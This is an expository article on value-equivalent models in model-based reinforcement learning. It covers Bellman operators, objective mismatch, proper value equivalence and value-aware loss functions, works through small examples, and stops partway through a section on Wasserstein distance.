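# Value-equivalent models in model-based reinforcement learning and what they leave out of the environment

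## Models, values and planning in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from rewards how to act well in an environment. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of the environment that predicts the reward and next state for each state and action. The agent can use the model to predict the results of actions before trying them in the real environment, where every trial takes time and some cause damage.

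Most designers train the model to predict what the agent will observe next. Some train it to predict only what planning uses, which is rewards and values (estimates of future reward). A model is value-equivalent if value calculations made with it match those made with the real environment for a chosen set of policies and functions, even if the model gets much else wrong.

### The decision problem

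The usual mathematical description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. In the notation of Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it has five parts:

- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states the environment can be in;
- $\mathcal{A}$, the set of actions open to the agent;
- $r(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
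- $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In cartpole, a standard test problem, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The actions are pushes on the cart, and the agent earns reward as long as the pole stays up.

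A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state, if the agent follows the policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the agent receives $t$ steps after the start.

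The action value is the same sum with the first action fixed. The agent takes $a$ now and leaves every later choice to the policy:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \text{ with action } a \,\right]$$

The agent wants a policy whose values are as high as possible. If it had the action values of such a policy, it could simply take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. The hard part is computing values, and the basic tool for that is the Bellman operator:

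$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),\, S' \sim p(\cdot \mid s, A)}\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

The Bellman operator for a policy $\pi$ turns a guess $v$ at the values into a new guess, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted old guess at the next state, averaged over actions and next states. The first guess can be any function that assigns a number to each state, and applying the operator repeatedly always converges to $v_\pi$. For example, if the policy never leaves a state and earns a reward of 1 there at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and approaches the true value, 10.

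### What the agent does with a model

The agent normally does not know $r$ and $p$. Model-free methods average over real experience instead. A model-based agent learns approximations $\tilde r$ and $\tilde p$ and substitutes them for $r$ and $p$ in the Bellman operator. In their survey of 46 papers, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) reduce the procedure to a loop in which the agent acts in the environment, stores what happened, updates the model, updates the policy, and starts again. The main advantage of learning a model is that the agent can improve with fewer real interactions.

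Agents use the model in two ways, which differ in when the calculation takes place.

In decision-time planning, the agent consults the model just before it acts. For board games and other problems with separate, countable moves, the common method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations and uses learned value estimates to decide which branches to extend. For robots and other continuous systems it is model-predictive control. The agent compares many short action sequences in the model, carries out only the first action of the best one, and plans afresh at the next step. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the score that one leading method, TD-MPC2, assigns to a candidate sequence of $N$ actions:

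$$V(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R(\tilde z_t, a_t) + \gamma^N Q(\tilde z_N, \pi(\tilde z_N))$$

Here $\tilde z_0$ represents the present situation, and the model computes each later $\tilde z_t$ from the one before. The predicted rewards cover the first $N$ steps, often only three, and a learned action value covers everything after them. A sequence of steps that the model predicts from its own outputs is called a rollout.

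In background planning, the policy trains in advance on imagined experience generated by the model, and the agent then acts by applying the policy without any search. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture introduced this pattern in 1990, and the Dreamer family of agents is its best-known modern form. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which presents the second Dreamer agent, reports that it can run 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor because it does not need to generate images while the policy learns.

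*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a trade-off between planning at decision time and planning in the background. An agent that plans at decision time can adapt immediately to a changed goal, but it is exposed to the model's errors at every step. Background planning does its computation during training, which produces an agent that acts quickly but adapts less easily. Many systems combine the two. In DeepMind's MuZero, for example, a learned policy proposes moves and a search refines them.

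### The usual ways to train a model

If the agent observes the state directly, the standard method is maximum likelihood. Given a store $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded transitions, training adjusts $\tilde p$ so that it assigns high probability to the next states that really followed:

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

A separate loss, usually the squared error, fits the predicted rewards. Neither loss refers to the use the agent will make of the model.

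Images need more machinery, since a camera frame has thousands of numbers and most of them are of no interest. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes the usual components. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, the internal vector in which the model represents the situation. Latent dynamics roll that vector forward in time. A decoder turns it back into an observation, and the comparison with the real observation supplies a training signal, the reconstruction loss. DreamerV3 combines these parts in one objective, which Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *STARWM*, write as

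$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid h_t)\big]\Big]$$

The latent state has two parts here: $h_t$, a running memory of the past, and $z_t$, which the encoder produces from that memory and the current image $o_t$. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The next two measure how well the model predicts the reward $r_t$ and $c_t$, a flag for whether the episode continues. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It brings the encoder's distribution over $z_t$ and the one the model predicts from memory alone closer together, so that rollouts can continue without further images.

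There is a theoretical reason to expect that accuracy is enough. Write $J$ for the expected discounted return of a policy, $\epsilon_m$ for the average error of the model (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence) on the kind of data it was fitted to, and $\epsilon_\pi$ for a limit on how far the policy in question departs from the one that collected the data. A version of the "simulation lemma" in the survey by Wei and colleagues then states

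$$|J_{\tilde p}(\pi) - J_p(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Shrink both errors and the model's verdict on the policy approaches the truth. The guarantee is loose, though. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the first coefficient is about 14,000 times $R_{\max}$, while no return can exceed 100 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound tells a designer nothing until the errors are minute. In a complex environment a model of limited size may never get there, however much data it has. And keeping $\epsilon_\pi$ small means staying close to the old policy, when the point of the exercise is to find a better one.

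In one-step training, the model always predicts from a real state, but in a rollout each prediction starts from the previous one. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, point out that small local errors then compound, and that one-step training never trains the model on the inputs its own errors produce.

### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem of training a model for one objective and using it for another. Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded transitions most likely, while control searches for the actions that bring the most reward. The best model for the first objective may not be the best for the second.

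The team compared likelihood with the resulting reward for 1,000 learned models of cartpole and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. On data from expert runs, higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward. On data spread over the whole state space, the trend disappeared. They then took one good cartpole model and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Because they searched for this failure deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, but it does prove that two models with nearly the same likelihood can lead to very different rewards.

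The mismatch can arise without sabotage, as when the background of a scene moves. Zhang and colleagues trained DreamerV3 to control simulated bodies from camera images, first with the normal plain scenery and then with a video playing behind the body. The return fell from 954 to 327 on the walking task and from 895 to 73 on the cheetah's running task, even though the runs with video had three times as many training steps. The reconstruction loss sums errors over all pixels, whether or not they matter to the task, so each region counts in proportion to its area, and the video fills most of the frame. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) similarly reports that Dreamer keeps up with competing methods on clean scenes but makes little progress once natural video fills the background.

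Zhang and colleagues used a simpler test to examine what the latent state holds in such a case. A geometric shape covering roughly 2% to 20% of the image sits on random video frames. The agent's actions change the kind of shape, its size and its colour, while its position jumps at random and doesn't help predict anything. They trained small classifiers to read these properties from DreamerV3's latent state. The classifiers recovered position almost exactly. They identified the kind of shape correctly 69% of the time straight after encoding and 29% of the time after a 15-step rollout, where chance is 25%.

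Removing the decoder is an obvious remedy, but it works unevenly. R2-Dreamer, which does not reconstruct images, still scored 936 on the walking task when the video played in order. When the frames came in random order, it scored 158, while DreamerV3 scored 517.

Pong has the reverse problem because the part that matters is tiny. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents and examined their models separately. In some rollouts the ball vanished or changed direction for no reason. New policies trained entirely inside the frozen models did badly in the real game. With the agent STORM, the score dropped from 18.7 to −21, the worst possible. The team suspected that the ball gets too little weight in training. Adding reconstruction loss on the ball's pixels improved the results for four of the five models, though none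 came near the maximum score of 21. Most of the original agents still played well, so a model that is a poor simulator can help train a good policy.

Not every planning failure comes from the model. Chang and colleagues consider a chain of states in which only one of ten actions leads forward and the others make reward unreachable. Even with a perfect model, a random search over 1,000 action sequences finds the way through three steps with probability 0.63, and through ten steps with a probability of about one in ten million. In their experiments with learned models, adding model-predictive control helped one agent and harmed another whose model was about equally accurate. They attribute the harm to value estimates that were too high for the actions the search picked. A better choice of what the model predicts would not fix that problem.

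Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that planning does not need a model that is accurate everywhere, and that a model of finite size could not be one anyway. They see an old mismatch returning in video-generating models, which researchers often judge by picture quality even when the purpose is control. Grimm and colleagues conclude that limited capacity should go to whatever the planning will use, and rewards are a natural guide to what it will use. In a task where the agent must catch a ball in a cup, Zhang and colleagues' system tended to lose track of the ball, which moves only passively. When reward prediction helped to decide which parts of the image to keep, the return against random video frames rose from 98 to 303.

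But a reward is specific to one task. Oh names reuse as a main reason to learn a model, because the dynamics stay the same when the goal changes and an agent that has learned them need not start over. The video behind the walking figure is irrelevant as long as the agent is rewarded only for walking. If the next task rewards the agent for reacting to something in the video, a model that leaves the video out won't help. The following sections examine what a model keeps and loses when an agent trains it only on rewards and values, and when the loss matters.

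## What it means for two models to be value equivalent

A planning method that works with values uses its model to compute Bellman updates. Grimm and colleagues therefore compare models by their updates alone. A model in their sense is a pair $m = (r, p)$ of a reward function and transition probabilities, and the environment is such a pair too. Take a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. Relative to these two sets, a model $\tilde m$ is value equivalent to $m$ if both give the same update for every pairing of a policy with a function:

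$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The operator on the left uses the rewards and probabilities of $m$, and the one with the tilde uses those of $\tilde m$. Usually $m$ is the environment and $\tilde m$ is the model the agent has learned.

The designer uses the two sets to specify what the model is for. $\Pi$ holds the policies that the agent may want to evaluate, and $\mathcal{V}$ holds the value estimates it may produce while doing so. A function in $\mathcal{V}$ need not be the value function of any policy.

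A model can be value equivalent to the environment without matching its transition probabilities, because these affect a Bellman update only through the average value of the next state, $\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$. Suppose $v$ assigns 0, 5 and 10 to three states, and an action in the environment leads to the first or the third with equal chance. A model in which the action always leads to the second state gives the same update, although the action never leads there in the environment.

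### Two rooms that pay the same

In a small example, an agent in a start state can go left to room K or right to room G. In either room, every action gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A fourth state, the end, gives no reward, and the agent never leaves it. The discount factor is 0.9.

Rooms K and G are each worth 1, and the end is worth 0. The start is worth 0.9 whichever way the agent goes, because the reward comes one step later. All policies therefore have the same value function.

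Now take a model that is correct except that it swaps the rooms, so that left leads to G and right leads to K. It gives both actions their true value of 0.9, and it gives every policy its true value in every state. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the true value function, this model is value equivalent to the environment even when $\Pi$ contains all policies. Only a function that differs between K and G exposes the error:

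| Function | Number at K | Number at G | Update at the start for "left", environment | Same update, swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True value function | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 in K, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Such a function must also meet a policy that favours one of the actions. If the policy goes left with probability $q$, the updates for a function $f$ at the start differ by

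$$0.9\,(2q-1)\,\big(f(K) - f(G)\big)$$

which is zero for a policy that tosses a fair coin.

The swapped model is one of infinitely many value-equivalent models. Let left lead to K with probability $x$ and right lead to K with probability $y$, with both leading to G otherwise. Every choice of $x$ and $y$ gives the true values. If $x = y$, the action does not affect where the agent goes, so the model can leave it out. Grimm and colleagues want to exploit this freedom. Since equivalent models serve the planner equally well, the agent can choose the one that is easiest to learn or store.

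### Larger sets leave fewer models

For each pair of a policy in $\Pi$ and a function in $\mathcal{V}$, the model must satisfy one equation per state. Enlarging $\Pi$ or $\mathcal{V}$ adds equations, which can remove models from the class but never add any.

Only the true model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to all policies and all functions. For the policy that always chooses action $a$, the Bellman operator returns $r(s,a)$ when applied to the function that is zero everywhere, and $r(s,a) + \gamma\, p(s' \mid s,a)$ when applied to the function that is 1 at one state $s'$ and 0 elsewhere. A model that agrees with the environment on all of these updates therefore has the right rewards and transition probabilities.

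The class also depends on which models the agent can represent. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of these models and $\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})$ the subset that is value equivalent to the environment. The environment is value equivalent to itself, so this subset can be empty only if $\mathcal{M}$ does not contain the environment. A small neural network, for example, may be unable to represent the true dynamics under any setting of its parameters. In that case, $\mathcal{M}(\Pi, \mathcal{V})$ is empty if $\Pi$ contains all policies and $\mathcal{V}$ all functions, but with smaller sets it may still contain a model that is exact for the planner's purposes. In the two-room example, an agent whose models cannot take the action into account cannot represent the true dynamics, but it can represent the model with $x = y$.

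State abstraction, an older approach, merges states that have the same action values. In the example, it would merge K and G into a single room. Value equivalence instead keeps the states separate and compares models of how one state leads to another. According to the paper, merging is a special case of value equivalence, obtained by choosing functions that are constant within each group of merged states.

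### Which functions and policies add anything

Many additions to the two sets put no new constraint on the model. When the rewards are known, a model that gives correct updates for two functions also gives correct updates for every weighted sum of them, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A function adds a constraint only if it is linearly independent of the functions already in $\mathcal{V}$, meaning that no weighted sum of them produces it. In an environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, every function is a weighted sum of any $|\mathcal{S}|$ independent ones, so $\mathcal{V}$ needs no more than that. If an agent computes its value estimates as weighted sums of $d$ fixed features, including those $d$ features in $\mathcal{V}$ is enough to account for every estimate it can form.

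The 2020 paper also states this result for models with learned rewards, but there it needs the added condition that the weights in the sum add up to 1. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to a state where $v$ is 10. With a discount of 0.9, the update is 9. A model that predicts a reward of 9 and a next state where $v$ is 0 also gives 9. For the function $2v$, however, the environment gives 18 and the model still gives 9. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) restates the result with the condition on the weights.

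Policies combine in a similar way. A policy's update in a state is the average of the updates for the single actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so a model that is right for each action is right for every mixture. It is therefore enough for $\Pi$ to contain, for each state and action, a policy that always takes that action in that state. The $|\mathcal{A}|$ policies that each repeat one action everywhere are sufficient. In the two-room example, a model that is right for "always left" and "always right" is also right for the infinitely many policies that mix the two actions.

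Grimm and colleagues also calculate how fast the class shrinks when the rewards are known. Its dimension is the number of quantities in the transition probabilities that can still vary independently. With no constraints, this is $(|\mathcal{S}|-1)\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|$. There is one distribution over next states for each state and action, and its last probability follows from the others. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the dimension is at most

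$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

For 4 states and 2 actions, as in the two-room example, the unconstrained dimension is 24 and the bound is $4(8 - mk)$:

| | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 policy | 28 | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 policies | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The bound falls in proportion to the number of policies times the number of functions. Each new function lowers it by 4 with one policy and by 8 with two. Two policies and four functions bring it to zero, which leaves only the true model. One policy can never bring it to zero, because it provides too little information to separate the effects of two actions.

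The bound is often far too high. One entry in the table exceeds 24, the dimension with no constraints, because the proof does not use the fact that probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. In the two-room example all policies share one value function, so the bound for two policies and this function is 24, but only $x$ and $y$ can vary. The start's next state must have an average value of 1, the highest value of any state, and only K and G have that value. Every other transition must lead to an average value of 0, and only the end has a value of 0.

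The policies must also be linearly independent in every state. The proof uses this condition, but the paper's definition of independence does not require it. Two policies that both go left in three of the four states and differ only in the last satisfy the definition, and with four functions the formula gives zero free quantities. But neither policy ever goes right in the first three states, so the model may predict anything for that action there, and nine quantities remain free.

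### What a planner encounters

Only a small part of all possible functions may matter to a planner. In the two-room example, a single Bellman update gives K and G the same value whatever the first guess was, since each value becomes 1 plus the discounted guess for the end. A planner that starts from zero everywhere never produces a function that distinguishes the rooms, so it gets the same results from the swapped model and the environment at every step.

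Grimm and colleagues prove a general version. It applies to a set of functions that is closed under Bellman updates, meaning that updating any function in the set, under any policy, gives a function in the set. If a model is value equivalent for all policies and for this set, a planner that starts inside the set reaches the same solution with the model as with the environment. The designer would have to know such a set in advance, and usually does not. They suggest using the value functions of various policies, or functions sampled from those the agent can represent. In their experiments, planning worked better with models trained on such functions than with maximum-likelihood models of the same size.

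### Updates over several steps

The choice of functions remained an open problem after the 2020 paper. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed it by comparing models over several updates in a row. Two models are order-$k$ equivalent if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \qquad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V}$$

where the exponent means that the planner applies the operator $k$ times. The original definition is the case $k = 1$.

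The model that swaps K and G fails the one-step comparison on any function that assigns the two rooms different values, but it passes the two-step comparison on every function. Two steps after the start, the agent has reached the end by either route and collected the same reward, so the function's values at K and G no longer affect the result. A wrong model can therefore pass the comparison for all policies and all functions at order 2, but not at order 1.

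*Proper Value Equivalence* proves this with ring-shaped environments. In the smallest one, the agent alternates between states A and B whatever it does, and receives a reward of 1 for leaving A and 0 for leaving B. In a false model, the agent never moves, and receives a reward of about 0.526 per step in A or about 0.474 in B. With a discount of 0.9, two steps give a discounted reward of 1 from A and 0.9 from B in both the environment and the model. After two steps, the agent is also in its starting state in both, so the two-step updates agree for every function. The three-step updates differ. From A, the environment gives a discounted reward of 1.81 and ends in B, while the model gives about 1.43 and ends in A.

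If $k$ divides $K$ and the set of functions is closed under Bellman updates, every order-$k$ equivalent model is also order-$K$ equivalent. The reverse can fail, so the class of equivalent models tends to grow with the order. For example, agreement over two steps implies agreement over four or six steps, but does not imply agreement over three.

As $k$ grows without limit, the starting function loses its influence, because repeated Bellman updates converge to the policy's value function from any first guess. The comparison then concerns value functions only. Grimm and colleagues call a model proper value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ if it belongs to

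$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\, \tilde m \in \mathcal{M} : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi \,\}$$

where $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value function of $\pi$ in the model and $v_\pi$ its value function in the environment. The designer now has to choose only the policies.

Checking whether a model preserves a policy's true value function $v_\pi$ takes one update of $v_\pi$, not infinitely many. A policy's Bellman operator leaves exactly one function unchanged, the policy's value function. So if the model's operator leaves $v_\pi$ unchanged, $v_\pi$ is also the policy's value function in the model.

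### Why several models remain

Proper value equivalence compares each policy's update only on that policy's own value function. Adding policies therefore adds only value functions from this environment to the comparison, and these may leave large parts of the dynamics undetermined. In the two-room example, every value function gives K and G the same number, so testing all policies would still not reveal the swap. Errors in any state variable that has no effect on values, such as the pattern of a moving background, would also go undetected.

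A proper value-equivalent model can also change the timing of rewards. In the two-room example, it could give a reward of 0.9 immediately for either action at the start and then end the episode. In the ring, the false model has the true values, about 5.26 for A and 4.74 for B, although it never moves between them.

Grimm and colleagues observed the class of value-equivalent models grow in Four Rooms, a grid of 104 squares in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering one corner. Moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. The team trained 120 randomly initialized models towards equivalence of order 1, 30, 40, 50, 60 and infinity, for 500,000 steps each. They then reduced each model to two coordinates and measured how widely the models were spread. Both the spread and the region of models that led to good policies grew with the order. In one of the proper value-equivalent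 models, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, but the model's errors cancelled out in the values.

### Why any of them will do for planning

If $\Pi$ contains all policies, a policy that is optimal in any proper value-equivalent model is also optimal in the environment, because every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment. An agent can therefore plan with any model in the class without finding out which one is the true one.

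The ranking has to be correct only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. In a finite decision problem, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Suppose a deterministic policy is optimal in the model but not in the environment. Then some other deterministic policy does at least as well in every state of the environment and better in at least one. Both policies have the same values in the model as in the environment, so the other policy is also better in the model, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy is optimal there.

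Dropping the random policies from $\Pi$ can make the class of value-equivalent models larger. Suppose that in some state, going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while going right gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. A model wrongly predicts that going right also ends the episode. In both the environment and the model, the state is worth 1 under "always left" and 0 under "always right". A policy that tosses a coin at each step eventually goes left in the environment, so the state is worth about 0.91. In the model, the episode ends after the first toss, so the state is worth 0.5. The model gives the wrong value for this policy, but it still leads the agent to the best policy, which is to go left.

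A larger class of value-equivalent models helps when the agent can represent few models, because the class is more likely to include one that the agent can represent. Grimm and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms with models whose transition matrices had limited rank, which restricts how many independent patterns of next states a model can contain. They trained one group of models on the values of deterministic policies and another on the values of policies that choose randomly in some states. The deterministic group's advantage in planning grew as the rank limit tightened.

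### When one policy is missing

The guarantee can fail if even one deterministic policy is missing from $\Pi$. Suppose an agent stands in a hall. Going left earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while going right earns no reward and leads to a vault. In the vault, going left earns no reward, going right earns a reward of 1, and either action ends the episode. The discount is again 0.9. A faulty model omits the way into the vault and predicts that going right in the hall ends the episode with no reward.

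| Action in the hall | Action in the vault | Value of the hall, environment | Value of the hall, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.9 | 0 |

The model gives the correct value for the vault under all four policies and for the hall under three of them. If $\Pi$ contains only those three, the model is proper value equivalent, but an agent that plans with it takes the 0.5 and leaves, while the best policy is worth 0.9. Grimm and colleagues argue more generally that a policy missing from $\Pi$ may be the only optimal one, and the model could then undervalue it. They conclude that, without further knowledge of the environment or the agent, equivalence for all deterministic policies defines the largest class of models that guarantees optimal planning.

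The one-step definition is stricter here because it can apply one policy's Bellman operator to another policy's value function. For example, the value function of "left, then right" is 1 in the vault. Applying the Bellman operator of "right, then left" to that function gives the hall a value of 0.9 in the environment and 0 in the faulty model. The faulty model therefore fails the one-step definition with the same three policies if $\mathcal{V}$ contains their value functions.

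For the same reason, $|\mathcal{A}|$ policies are no longer enough under proper value equivalence. A model in which going right in the hall gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode is correct for "always left" and for "always right". But it also assigns a value of 0.9 to the policy that goes right in the hall and left in the vault, whose value in the real environment is 0.

An environment with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions has $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ deterministic policies. Four Rooms has 104 squares and four actions, which gives about $4 \times 10^{62}$ policies. No agent can train on all of them, as Grimm and colleagues acknowledge. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, MuZero's training loss enforces proper value equivalence for a single policy, the agent's current one.

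### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only the reward $r$ in the definition, and a model that reproduces the environment's values under $r$ may be wrong under any other reward. If only room K gave a reward, for instance, an agent planning with the swapped model would go to G. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in a maze with a single goal. The best achievable value of a position there depends only on its distance to the goal, so you can't tell from the values which of two equally distant positions a move leads to.

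*From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) uses a much stricter standard, under which two sets of transition probabilities are equivalent only if they have the same optimal actions for every reward function. The two-room environment and its swapped model do not meet this standard.

The guarantee also covers only the average return, not how much the return varies. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of 0, and the second gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. A model in which both actions give 0 assigns every policy its true value of 0. With a discount of 0.5, always taking the second action produces a return anywhere between −2 and 2, while the model predicts exactly 0. A risk-averse agent should choose the first action, but the two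 actions are identical in this model. Kastner and colleagues prove that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal plans only for objectives that depend on the average return alone. A model that reproduces the whole distribution of returns for every policy would be enough for any attitude to risk, but they consider such models impractical to learn in general.

Finally, the guarantee requires exact equality, which training rarely achieves. In *Approximate Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues bound the loss that small errors can cause. If a model's value for every policy is within $\epsilon$ of the true value in every state, the policy that is best under the model falls short of the optimum by at most $2\epsilon$. In the worst case, the model underestimates the value of the optimal policy by $\epsilon$ and overestimates the value of the chosen policy by $\epsilon$.

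The loss can be much larger when the error is in the updates. Suppose a model's $k$-step updates are off by at most $\epsilon$ for all policies, and the agent applies them to estimated value functions that are themselves off by at most $\delta$. The loss in value is then at most

$$\frac{2\,(\epsilon + 2\gamma^k \delta)}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one-step updates, this comes to $200\epsilon + 396\delta$. With ten-step updates it is about $21\epsilon + 38\delta$, although a model's errors are likely to be larger over ten steps than over one. These are worst cases, but a nearly equivalent model can lead to a noticeably worse policy when distant rewards are barely discounted.

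When a model cannot be exactly value equivalent, training it on more functions does not always help. Grimm and colleagues trained rank-limited models of Four Rooms on between 1 and 19 random functions. Among the models with the lowest rank, some trained on few functions planned better than others trained on many. A small model can satisfy a few value-equivalence equations closely or many poorly, and in these cases satisfying a few closely led to better planning.

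## Loss functions that train a model on its value predictions

An agent can't directly check whether its model is value equivalent, because that depends on the environment's true transition probabilities and the agent has only recorded transitions. It instead trains the model by minimizing a value-aware loss, which falls as the model's value predictions improve. The published losses differ mainly in which functions they use to compare the model with the environment, and therefore in what the designer must know in advance.

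### Guarding against the worst function

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced value-aware model learning. They argue that fitting the whole distribution of next states is more work than planning requires. If the planner is going to use a function $v$, the only error that matters for a state and action is the error in the average value of the next state:

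$$\Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v(s')\Big|$$

*Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a maximum-likelihood loss penalises a model for confusing two states of equal value, while a value-aware loss does not.

The agent does not know its eventual value function when it starts to train the model. Farahmand and colleagues therefore have the designer choose a class $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that the planner might produce, and they score the model on the worst of them:

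$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAML}}(\tilde p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}}\ \Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v(s')\Big|^2\ \right]$$

The maximum is inside the average, so the worst function can differ for each state and action. In practice, recorded transitions replace $p$. The loss covers only the transition probabilities, so the agent must know the rewards or learn them separately.

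In the earlier example, an action leads to the first or third of three states with equal chance, while the model always predicts the second. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the function with values 0, 5 and 10, the loss is zero. Adding a function with values 0, 0 and 10 raises the loss to 25, because that function's average over next states is 5 in the environment and 0 in the model.

Training has to find the model with the smallest worst-case error over the functions in $\mathcal{V}$, and this nested problem is hard to solve in general. It becomes manageable if every function in $\mathcal{V}$ is a weighted sum of fixed features and the weight vector has length at most $B$. The worst-case error is then $B$ times the length of the difference between the true and predicted average features, so training doesn't have to search over functions.

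A good maximum-likelihood model also has a small value-aware loss. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, gives the chain of inequalities, which for a single state and action is

$$\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \Big|\sum_{s'} (p - \tilde p)\, v\Big| \ \le\ \lVert p - \tilde p \rVert_1\, v_{\max} \ \le\ \sqrt{2\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)}\ v_{\max}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value that any function in the class takes. But the bound can be very loose. With values up to 100 and a divergence of only 0.02, it still allows an error of 20. At the other extreme, if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only functions that are constant over all states, the value-aware loss is zero for every model, however large the divergence.

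### A broad class brings back full prediction

A cautious designer might choose a large class to be safe. A natural choice is the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at two states never differ by more than the distance between the states. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that with this class the worst-case error equals the Wasserstein distance between the true and the predicted distribution:

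$$\max_{v\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \Big|\sum_{s'} \big(p(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, v(s')\Big| = W\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\ \tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)$$

In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) explain such distances as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far.

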